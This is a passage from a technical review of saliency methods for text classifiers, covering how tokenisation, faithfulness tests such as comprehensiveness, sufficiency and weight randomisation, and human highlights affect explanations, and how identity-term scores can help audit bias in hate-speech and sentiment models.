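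Some words carry their negation in a prefix or suffix, and a saliency map can show that affix separately only if the tokeniser splits it from the rest of the word. Truong and colleagues tested 2,089 such English words, including "unintended". BERT's tokeniser kept the negative affix as a separate token in 52% of them, RoBERTa's in 61%, GPT-4's in 67% and Flan-T5's in 75%.

Most failures left the affix inside a longer token. For example, the "il" of "illogical" can end up in the token "ill". The map then has no separate token for the negation, and a reader who sees "ill" highlighted might think the classifier had reacted to a word about sickness. The model may still process the negation correctly. After training on the task, BERT distinguished negated from non-negated words with 95% accuracy, even though its tokenizer split almost half of the affixes incorrectly.

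A tokeniser that follows grammar avoids the problem. Altinok split Turkish words into stems and suffixes, so that "gelmeyecekti" ("was not going to come") became "gel", "me", "yecek" and "ti", where "me" marks the negation. In a sentiment model that read whole words, the map highlighted phrases such as "memnun etmedi" ("did not satisfy"). When the model read stems and suffixes instead, the negation suffixes themselves got strong weights.

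These maps are easier to read, but they aren't evidence that gradient-based maps would improve. Altinok used LIME with LSTM networks and showed only selected examples, without testing whether the highlighted suffixes drove the predictions.

### Languages that split more

Zhao and Aletras looked more directly at whether splitting makes maps less faithful, comparing two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, with models trained for a single language. For five attribution methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, they measured how much removing the highest-scoring tokens lowered the prediction's probability (comprehensiveness) and how well those tokens alone preserved it (sufficiency).

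In English, Spanish and French, the more a multilingual model split words compared with its single-language counterpart, the worse its maps scored relative to that counterpart's (correlations of −0.79 to −0.91). But these correlations come from only six pairs of models, with the three XLM-R pairs clustered at one end and the three mBERT pairs at the other, so any other difference between XLM-R and mBERT could produce the same pattern. mBERT also goes against the idea that more splitting makes maps worse, since it split more words than the single-language BERT models but its maps scored higher.

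Model size is one such difference. When Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R with a larger version that uses the same tokeniser, the average sufficiency gap grew from −0.100 to −0.186, an increase that tokenisation can't account for.

A second experiment better isolates the tokeniser's effect. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R and the English RoBERTa the tokeniser and matching embeddings of a French RoBERTa, then tested them on French tasks. The table shows results relative to a random ranking, which scores 1.

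| Model | Tokeniser | Sufficiency, gradient × input | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, gradient × input | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.198 | 1.232 | 1.267 | 1.667 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.193 | 1.225 | 1.321 | 1.474 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.242 | 1.246 | 1.266 | 1.435 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.065 | 1.015 | 1.035 | 1.069 |

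XLM-R's saliency maps barely beat a random ranking when the model used its own tokeniser. Switching to the French tokeniser brought them close to the French model's maps, although most of the network was still XLM-R's.

Part of this improvement may come from the test, which removes a fixed percentage of tokens. In a model that splits words into more tokens, the same percentage covers fewer whole words. mBERT splits the Spanish word "desagradable" ("unpleasant") into "desa", "##grada" and "##ble". If one of these is removed, the other two may still be enough to identify the word. Zhao and Aletras also used a softer test, which disturbs every token in proportion to its score instead of removing only the top ones. On that test, comprehensiveness for integrated gradients was almost the same for all four models, between 1.099 and 1.102.

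Basu and Chakraborty argue that splitting a word spreads its importance over several tokens and dilutes each score, but they didn't measure this effect separately. Their results show no simple relation between splitting and faithfulness. They kept the top 20% of tokens in each text and counted how often these preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, so 50% is chance level. For GPT-2, maps based on attention weights reached 65.4% in Hindi, which had 8.1 times as many tokens per character as English, but only 15.8% in French, which had 1.8 times as many. For Llama 3.1 the order was reversed, with 44.6% in Hindi and 80.8% in French.

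The French figure for GPT-2 varied between the paper's experiments. With 20% of the tokens kept, it was 37.6% on English reviews translated into French and 49.0% in another experiment. The texts for each language also came from different collections, so some of the variation between languages may be due to the datasets. The safest conclusion is that a map's quality in English is a poor guide to its quality in another language, and that fertility alone doesn't predict the difference.

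### More pieces need more runs

Finer splitting creates a separate problem for LIME and for versions of SHAP that run the classifier on randomly masked copies of a text. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, prove a lower limit on the number of runs $T$ needed to identify the $k$ features that matter among $d$. It is roughly

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

where $C$ is the most information that a single run can provide. Below the limit, no way of analysing the results is reliable.

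If every word splits into 2.5 pieces and all the pieces of an important word matter, both $k$ and $d$ grow by a factor of 2.5. Their ratio stays the same, so the minimum number of runs grows by the same factor. If only one piece of each important word matters, $k$ stays the same and the minimum grows less. With 20 words, two of which matter, it grows by 40%.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested finer splitting on an image, using 300 runs and a simple artificial model. The estimated map deteriorated as the number of image segments approached 150 and was nearly useless at around 300. Applying this to text is an inference, but a 100-word comment would reach 300 tokens at three tokens per word. A setting that works for English could therefore produce mostly noise in a language whose words split into more tokens. Masking whole words reduces the number of features.

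Gradient methods avoid this limit because one backward pass scores every token. They still leave the auditor with pieces to join.

### Names, spellings and dialects in an audit

The experiments above compared languages and negative affixes, not the names of social groups, so the implications for hate-speech audits are inferences from how tokenisers and joining rules work.

Take the earlier classifier $g \cdot c$, which multiplies a group's name by a hostile context. If the name has $n$ pieces and the classifier needs all of them to recognise it, the formula becomes

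$$f = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n\, c$$

where each $a_i$ is 1 if that piece is present. In a hostile context, integrated gradients from zero give every factor $1/(n+1)$, as does SHAP when it removes single tokens.

| Pieces in the name | Score by sum | Score by mean or maximum | Effect of deleting the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

The classifier treats all three names identically, but an auditor who used the sum would think the four-piece name mattered most, and one who used the mean or the maximum would think it mattered least. If the classifier recognised the name from one piece and ignored the others, the sum and the maximum would both stay at 0.5, but the mean would still fall with more pieces. A difference between two groups' average scores may therefore reflect the tokeniser's vocabulary and not the classifier's treatment of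 the groups. Names that are rare in the tokeniser's training text are most likely to be affected, and these will often belong to small minorities.

An auditor who searches the map for tokens that match a list of identity terms will miss every term that the tokeniser splits. The auditor can match character positions in the original text instead, and collect all the tokens that overlap with each term. Averaging scores by token across a dataset doesn't give a reliable score for a split term, because different words share pieces. mBERT splits the Spanish word "defectos" ("defects") into "def", "##ecto" and "##s", and the average score for "##s" mixes scores from this word with scores from many others that end in "s".

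Splitting words can also distort methods that keep only the highest-scoring tokens. For example, Ebert and colleagues grouped comments by their five highest-scoring tokens. A name split into four tokens could fill four of those places, or none if its importance were divided so that each token scored too low.

Spelling causes similar differences within a single group. People may replace a letter in a slur with a digit or put a full stop in the middle to evade a filter, which will usually break the word into more pieces. The tokenisers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa store the space before a word as part of its token, so a name can have different tokens at the start of a comment and in the middle of a sentence. Spellings that reflect a dialect's pronunciation are probably rarer in training text than standard ones, so comments written by speakers of that dialect would get more fragmented maps for the same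 words.

A change in spelling can alter the prediction as well as the saliency map. When Truong and colleagues put a hyphen after negative prefixes, writing "un-intended" for "unintended", Llama 2's tokenizer kept 98% of the affixes intact, up from 66%. The model recognised 96% of the negated words, up from 77%.

Auditors can check a suspicious score for a name by respelling it so that it splits into different tokens but means the same to a reader, then comparing the map and the output for the two spellings. If the name's score changes a lot while the output stays the same, the original highlight may be largely due to how the tokeniser split the name. If the output changes too, the classifier treats the two spellings differently, and people who use one of them may have more of their comments removed.

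## How faithfulness is tested and why the tests disagree

When the studies above had no planted shortcut to look for, most of them judged saliency maps by removing the highlighted tokens and measuring how the output changed. Other tests compare a map with annotators' highlights, with other methods' maps, or with a map of the same network after its weights are scrambled. All these tests rest on different assumptions about what a faithful map looks like, so a map can pass one and fail another.

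### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $R$ be the tokens a map scores highest, $p(x)$ the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $p(x\setminus R)$ the probability without those tokens, and $p(R)$ the probability when only those tokens remain. The ERASER benchmark of 2020 introduced two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x)-p(x\setminus R)\qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = p(x)-p(R)$$

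High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted tokens, and low sufficiency is good because it means those tokens support the prediction without the rest. Sufficiency is negative if the tokens alone make the model more confident than the full text does. Both measures are still in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, calculates them for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

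In an invented example, a classifier gives "Those women are idiots and morons" a 0.90 probability of being hate speech, and two saliency maps each highlight one word.

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "idiots" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The map that highlights "women" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting "women" leaves the sentence with no target group, while deleting "idiots" still leaves an insult. The map that highlights "idiots" scores higher on sufficiency.

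Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of saliency scores, $I$ a random change to the input and $s$ the model's output. Infidelity is low if the scores predict the size of each change in the output. Doubling every score doesn't affect the ranking, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same, but infidelity usually changes. If deleting "women" changes the output by 0.4, a score of 0.4 predicts the effect exactly, while a score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.16.

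Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find that they fall into three groups: those that check whether scores predict changes in the output, those that check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes it, and those that check whether the highlighted features are enough to preserve it. They argue that the disagreement is not measurement error. A highlight on "women" could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough by itself, and a reader can't tell which from the map. The choice of test therefore has to depend on what the map is for. A moderator who wants to know whether a comment would have stayed online without a particular word needs a test like comprehensiveness, while an auditor who suspects that a group's name triggers the classifier by itself needs one like sufficiency.

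Some tests also favour methods that work the same way as the test. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with the completeness property trivially pass a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output. Likewise, occlusion scores tokens by deleting them one at a time, so an occlusion map can hardly fail a test based on single deletions.

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) checked four methods on BERT classifiers by deleting one token at a time. They recommended SHAP and a form of occlusion over gradients and integrated gradients. One of their examples contains a slur that BERT splits into two pieces. Deleting the first piece lowered the probability of misogyny by 0.2 percentage points, and deleting the second lowered it by 35.6. SHAP gave the first piece the higher score (0.52 against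 0.28), while occlusion (0.03 and 0.51) and plain gradients (0.19 and 0.32) ranked them in the same order as the deletions did. SHAP isn't necessarily wrong here, since it averages over many combinations of missing tokens, which single deletions don't test.

### Texts unlike the training data

In a deletion test, the output may change because information is missing, as the test assumes, or because a text with so many words removed is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

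Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, use the positive SST-2 excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" as an example. They either replaced its words with the marker for unknown words or deleted them, in order of their integrated gradients scores. The table shows the probability of "positive" at each step.

| Words removed so far | Replaced | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
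| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| "images" as well | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| "solemn" as well | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| "The" as well | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| "and" as well | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The classifier is almost as confident when given only the word "words" as when given the whole excerpt. With replacement, the comprehensiveness of this ranking is 0.27 for the top three words but only 0.04 for the top five, so the result depends heavily on how many words the tester replaces.

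Crothers and colleagues repeated the masking on whole datasets, continuing until the label changed. In Wikipedia Toxicity, 9% of comments never changed label with BERT, compared with 86% with RoBERTa, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, so BERT must have started calling most of the harmless ones toxic as their words disappeared. It is hard to see why that would make its saliency maps more faithful. Removing words from a polite comment shouldn't make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score on this test may be a sign of robustness. An earlier study had suggested that such gaps showed RoBERTa was less interpretable.

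The models' internal representations support the objection. On SST-2, where the sampled texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved a text's representation far from those of ordinary sentences. Masking a token moved the representations of longer comments less, but on average about 70% of a Wikipedia comment had to be masked before BERT's label changed. Crothers and colleagues conclude that these tests can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models.

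Even within one model, a comparison of methods may be skewed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that replacing tokens with a baseline favours methods that pick words far from that baseline in meaning, because replacing those words changes the input most.

Another approach is to replace the highlighted tokens with normal text instead of leaving gaps. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second language model to write the replacements, and the rewritten texts stayed within the normal range for the classifiers. Erasing the tokens, masking them or blocking attention to them often gave results that were out of distribution for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. But a rewrite also adds information. If "hate" becomes "love", the output changes partly because of "love", so the test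 measures the effect of the substitution.

Another reply is a retraining procedure called ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring features from all the training examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained on examples with gaps, but it isn't the model that the map explained, and it can learn from clues the original didn't use. If comments usually contain two insults and the original relied on the first, the new model can learn to use the second and lose little accuracy, which would make a correct map look wrong. Madsen and colleagues add that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input.

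*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the second model. During fine-tuning, the researchers mask random tokens in half of each batch so that the classifier learns to handle any pattern of gaps. They then check statistically that masked texts are in-distribution for the classifier, and count a map as faithful if masking its top tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones. This seems the best of the three replies for a developer who is still training a classifier, but it only addresses the problem of unusual inputs. A classifier that handled gaps perfectly could still produce the numbers for "women" and "idiots" above, and the two measures would still disagree.

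### Removing the unimportant words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure they called input reduction. They removed the lowest-scoring word, recalculated the scores and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. If the scores were accurate, the remaining words should be the ones important to the prediction. The scores were gradient × input, which on these models selected the same words for removal as deleting each word in turn.

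The experiments used models that are now outdated, on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about a picture (VQA). None of these is sentiment or hate-speech classification. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than zero, the score meant to be perfect.

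The reduced questions or sentences averaged about two words. People's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the originals to 31.7 with the reduced versions, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76% to 41%. When crowd workers compared a reduced text with one of the same length made by random deletion, they preferred each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", they removed "Broncos" first because it had the lowest saliency score. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence barely changed. The low score was correct because the model didn't rely on the word, so a map that highlighted "Broncos" would have been less faithful, even though it would have looked better.

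Their attempted remedy supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts, which lengthened the average reduced question on SQuAD from 2.3 words to 5.0 with no loss of accuracy. The gains were smaller on SNLI (1.5 to 2.2 words) and VQA (2.3 to 2.9). Some improvement was to be expected, since the models had trained on exactly this kind of input.

The maps are also part of the problem. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. A score describes a word's effect while the rest of the text is in place, and it can be useless two deletions later. Reading a map as a list of independent weights, and assuming that the pale words could all be removed at once, is therefore a mistake. The model's overconfidence on fragments and the reader's assumption of additivity both contribute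 to the strange results, and input reduction alone can't separate their effects.

For a toxicity classifier, it would also matter which label stays the same as words are removed. The classifier should still label a harmless comment harmless when only "did" is left, because the comment is almost empty. It would be much more worrying if the classifier still labeled a comment toxic after every insult had been removed.

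### Scrambled weights

A saliency map should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. For a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the map. If a method's maps hardly change, they must come from something other than the learned weights.

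If a saliency map barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, it mostly reflects something other than what the model learned. For images, that is often the picture itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this test on a photograph of a bird. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, but the bird's outline stayed visible in gradient × input maps because that method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. In a related test the book describes, researchers train a model on random labels and check that the map no longer highlights whatever would distinguish the true classes.

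Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the weight test on integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On an image network, the maps without the multiplication were only about half as similar to the originals in visual structure as the maps with it. On a BERT classifier for SST-2, both versions changed so much that the typical similarity was close to zero. The researchers attribute this difference between images and text to the lack of visible structure in embedding dimensions, and to the summing of hundreds of positive and negative terms into one token score, which cancels most of what the multiplication contributes.

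Integrated gradients passed on text and, in its usual form, failed on images. The failure on images depends on the similarity measure. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared pixel rankings instead of visual structure, the correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as they randomised the last layer. The text results were averaged over only ten inputs. They also conflict with earlier work on text classifiers, cited by Crothers and colleagues, in which a network with random weights could get the same attributions as a trained one.

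The outcome also varies with the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients passed, and so did guided backpropagation, a variant that had failed the original test.

The randomisation test can detect a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model, but it can't show whether a map that does depend on the model describes it correctly. If a method got every sign wrong, the maps from before and after randomisation would both be reversed and their similarity wouldn't change, so the method would pass whenever the correct version did. Integrated gradients passed on BERT, although the zero-baseline version often ranked a planted shortcut near the bottom in that model.

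### Agreement with human highlights

Comparing a saliency map with the annotators' highlights in HateXplain measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A common score divides the number of tokens that both the map and the annotators selected by the number that either selected. Calculating it doesn't require running the classifier on any altered text. If a classifier relied on full stops, a map that correctly showed this would score zero.

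Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, make a similar objection to overlap scores and instead mask the words that an explanation quotes. They score explanations written by large language models. When the model calls a post hateful, the score is the absolute change in the probability of hate after masking, so a quotation gets credit even if removing it makes the model rate the post as more likely to be hateful.

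The annotators also differ widely in which words they highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.49 for highlighted words in HateXplain and 0.42 for the labels. The overlap score between two annotators' highlights is only 0.35, below the 0.5 that benchmarks often require to count a model's highlight as a match. For one post about immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", and only the one who chose "offensive" highlighted the word "idiot".

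Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models to focus attention on the words people had highlighted, then used the attention weights as the explanation. They compared ten configurations on HateXplain. The configuration with the best overlap score (0.557) had a comprehensiveness of 0.380, while the one with the highest comprehensiveness (0.479) had an overlap of only 0.141. The first configuration also had the better sufficiency score (−0.010 against 0.067).

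Across all ten configurations, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.52. Because lower sufficiency is better, this means that configurations that did well on one tended to do well on the other, although the researchers call it a trade-off. More troubling, the usual version of sufficiency had a correlation of −0.46 with a "soft" version that shrinks each embedding instead of removing whole tokens, so configurations that did well on one version tended to do badly on the other. Neither correlation is precise, because there were only ten configurations.

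The study also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of highlights in 40 posts by judging whether the prediction would probably change without them. The raters had to guess, because they couldn't run the model. For one post, four of the five gave the top mark to a set of highlights that included "true", "if" and "do". These results show that training a model to highlight the words people expect doesn't reliably make those words more important to its prediction. The explanations were attention weights, so the study doesn't establish how well gradient maps would do.

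### When methods agree with each other

If several methods highlight the same word, an auditor may feel more confident that the model used it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this kind of inference on SST-2, using features inside a language model instead of words. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from these features and scored them with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

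To measure the features' real effects, they changed 116 of them one at a time and recorded how much each change shifted GPT-2's output toward "wonderful" or "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects for the non-linear classifier. The first column compares only their sizes, and the second also takes their signs into account.

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
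|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Of the correlations in the table, only the two of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the linear classifier, the methods agreed perfectly because their formulas become identical, and none of them predicted the direction of the effects.

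Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences in each of two ways, adding a clause with clear sentiment or deleting the only sentiment word. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores identified the features that the edit had changed. AUROC is the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so most of them did affect the model. The researchers suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Deletions also cause a problem for word maps, for the simpler reason that a map can't highlight a missing word.

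These results are only indirect evidence about gradient maps over words. The experiment scored internal features in one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had too few features to rule out modest correlations. The attribution methods explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. Some of the mismatch may arise because the classifiers and GPT-2 use different features, even if each score was accurate for its own classifier. In this study the methods agreed with each other without being accurate about the model of interest, but that doesn't establish that word maps are equally poor guides to causal effects.

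In the planted-shortcut test on BERT, gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients agreed almost exactly, probably because of LayerNorm, but both missed most of the single tokens planted in SST-2.

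## Saliency as a detector of bias against groups

Faithfulness tests measure the faithfulness of a whole saliency map, but an auditor looking for bias may need only the scores on identity terms. If those scores rise whenever a classifier treats groups differently, the auditor can use them to detect bias even when the rest of the map is unfaithful.

### Over-reaction to identity terms

Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless texts just because they mention a group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues that proposed measuring this bias with artificial test sets.

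In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used explanations to find this fault and then to reduce it. In one of their examples, a BERT classifier labelled two texts containing the word "black" as hateful. One was a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans, and the other was a post from the social network Gab that called black people backward.

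The researchers trained a linear classifier on 24,353 Gab posts and picked 25 identity terms from its most heavily weighted words. BERT has no single weight per word, so they scored its words with a form of occlusion called sampling and occlusion (SOC). SOC masks a word, measures how far the hate score falls, and averages the drop over versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. The average estimates the word's effect independent of its immediate context. BERT's 20 highest-scoring words included "Muslim", "islam", "jews" and "mexican". They also included "niro" and "nitrous", which share only their first letters with a racial slur, so their high scores may have come from a word piece they share with it.

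Kennedy and colleagues then added a penalty on these scores to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{w\in S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $\phi(w)$ is the score of word $w$, $S$ is the set of identity terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To count false alarms, they ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the identity terms, assuming that none of the articles is hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*. The table gives the results, in per cent, for classifiers trained on Gab. F1 combines missed hate speech and false alarms on Gab posts, and a higher score is better.

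| Training | False positives, original | False positives, reproduction | F1, original | F1, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2 | 29.5 | 67.9 | 60.1 |
| Identity terms removed | 10.2 | 15.7 | 63.4 | 57.8 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion | 10.6 | 9.8 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 16.8 | 25.4 | 69.5 | 64.2 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 9.9 | – | 66.7 | – |

The plain occlusion penalty reduced false positives substantially in both studies but also lowered F1 by nearly four points. The weaker SOC penalty improved F1 in both, but its effect on false positives was about the size of the variation between training runs. Both studies also trained classifiers on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and again tested them on New York Times articles. With the stronger SOC penalty, the false positive rate fell from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study but rose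 from 8.1% to 9.1% in the reproduction. The evidence is therefore better for the plain occlusion penalty than for the more elaborate SOC penalty.

A good classifier has to use the word "women" to recognise "I hate women" as hate speech, but a plain occlusion penalty discourages this. SOC averages over different neighbouring words, so penalising it mainly reduces the effect that "women" has regardless of context. This may be why the SOC penalty lowered F1 less.

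Liu and Avci (2019) had already used a gradient-based penalty in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small convolutional network on Wikipedia comments and penalized it so that the integrated gradients of identity terms moved towards zero. Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

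The average score of "gay" also fell, from 0.272 to 0.000, but the two nearly equal probabilities are better evidence of fairness because the training targeted the score directly. Liu and Avci also found an improvement on artificial sentences with interchangeable identity terms, where differences in error rates between the terms almost disappeared. The change was much smaller on real comments that mention these groups. The share of false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, and the share of false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%.

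### Names in a sentiment classifier

Ali and colleagues looked for gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on SST-2. They used their corrected gradient × input to explain the difference between the positive and negative logits, and compared the scores it gave to names in the film reviews.

Male and female names had similar distributions of scores, so there was no consistent gender bias. The names that pushed hardest towards a positive label included "lee", "barry" and "coen", which the researchers describe as common Western male names. Those that pushed hardest towards a negative label included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein".

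The ranking doesn't establish that the classifier prefers Western names. "Lee" is also a common Chinese and Korean surname, and in film reviews it could refer to Ang Lee as easily as to Spike Lee. "Coen" probably scores well because critics like the Coen brothers' films. Relying on a director's name would still be a shortcut, since the name is no reason to call a particular review positive, but the shortcut would be based on reputation rather than ethnicity.

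Ali and colleagues chose saliency over template sentences such as "<name> is a successful <job title>" because templates may be unlike anything in the training data. They also argue that their scores separate a name's contribution from that of the surrounding words, an advantage over counting how often each name occurs in positive reviews. But each score still comes from a particular sentence, and the attention layers have mixed the name's representation with its context. Swapping "chan" and "coen" within the same reviews would have been a more direct test that still used real sentences.

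### Scores on identity terms and unfair predictions

Wang and colleagues checked saliency scores against substitutions on thousands of comments, a comparison missing from the study of names. They selected comments from Civil Comments and Jigsaw that mention only one of the groups being compared: black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs against a group, since a slur is a legitimate reason to predict toxicity.

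BERT and RoBERTa learned the task from labelled comments, while Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were prompted to do it. The study excluded reasoning models because their predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning rather than the comment.

The researchers compared 16 variants of explanation methods. Eight were plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLift (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline), each pooled across embedding dimensions by the mean and by the L2 norm. The other eight were three ways of reading attention weights, occlusion with and without its sign, a version of SHAP, and two methods that each work on only one type of model.

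For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the mean is the usual signed score divided by the number of dimensions. The L2 version takes the length of the vector of products, so positive and negative products don't cancel. The resulting score has no sign and, for integrated gradients, no longer satisfies completeness.

Wang and colleagues gave each comment the score of its identity term or, if it had several, the score with the largest absolute value. They then correlated this score with individual unfairness, which measures how much the probability changes when another group's terms replace the original ones. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values.

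The table shows results for race on Civil Comments. It also gives each method's comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), averaged over several proportions of masked tokens.

| Method | BERT: correlation | BERT: compr. | BERT: suff. | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: compr. | Qwen3-4B: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | .50 | 4.82 | 2.99 | .32 | 12.30 | 16.09 |
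| Gradient, mean | .06 | 0.77 | 6.16 | .06 | 11.41 | 17.50 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | .49 | 4.89 | 2.95 | .32 | 12.35 | 16.27 |
| Gradient × input, mean | .30 | 7.44 | 1.70 | .17 | 9.99 | 18.82 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | .57 | 4.81 | 3.02 | .25 | 12.33 | 16.86 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | .45 | 10.68 | −0.36 | .04 | 14.21 | 16.12 |
| Occlusion | .62 | 13.16 | −0.90 | .27 | 20.05 | 13.73 |
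| Occlusion, absolute value | .66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | .26 | 22.48 | 20.36 |
| Attention weights | .62 | 4.50 | 3.20 | .14 | 10.34 | 17.20 |
| SHAP | .21 | 5.99 | 2.30 | .02 | 11.49 | 17.86 |
| DecompX (BERT only) | .40 | 16.08 | −2.77 | – | – | – |

As in the planted-shortcut test, the L2 norm of BERT's gradient worked and the mean did not. The norm was also among the best methods for Qwen3-4B, although it barely beat chance on Llama 3.2 in the test with singular and plural verbs. Integrated gradients in their usual signed form reached a respectable .45 in BERT but were close to zero in Qwen3-4B.

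The scores can help auditors decide which predictions to check first. When Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions at the median gradient norm of the identity term, the average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. An auditor who reviewed only the upper half would have found about 98% of the total unfairness.

Occlusion and the L2 methods also did well on other models, on Jigsaw, and in a smaller sentiment test with 1,000 tweets that mention men or women. They still worked when the list of identity terms was incomplete. When the researchers scored only a few pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, the correlations barely changed.

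### Faithful maps were not better detectors

The table gives little reason to choose a bias detector by its faithfulness. In BERT, DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers, had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But its correlation with unfairness was .40, lower than the gradient norm's, even though the gradient norm had less than a third of its comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients did much better on both faithfulness measures with the mean than with the L2 norm, but were worse at detecting unfairness.

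Occlusion is the clearest example. Taking absolute values of its scores reduced its comprehensiveness in BERT from 13.16 to 0.79, probably because this moved words that count against the prediction to the top of the ranking, and removing those words makes the model more confident. But its correlation with unfairness rose slightly, from .62 to .66. An identity term's strong effect on the prediction is relevant to fairness whether it raises or lowers the model's confidence.

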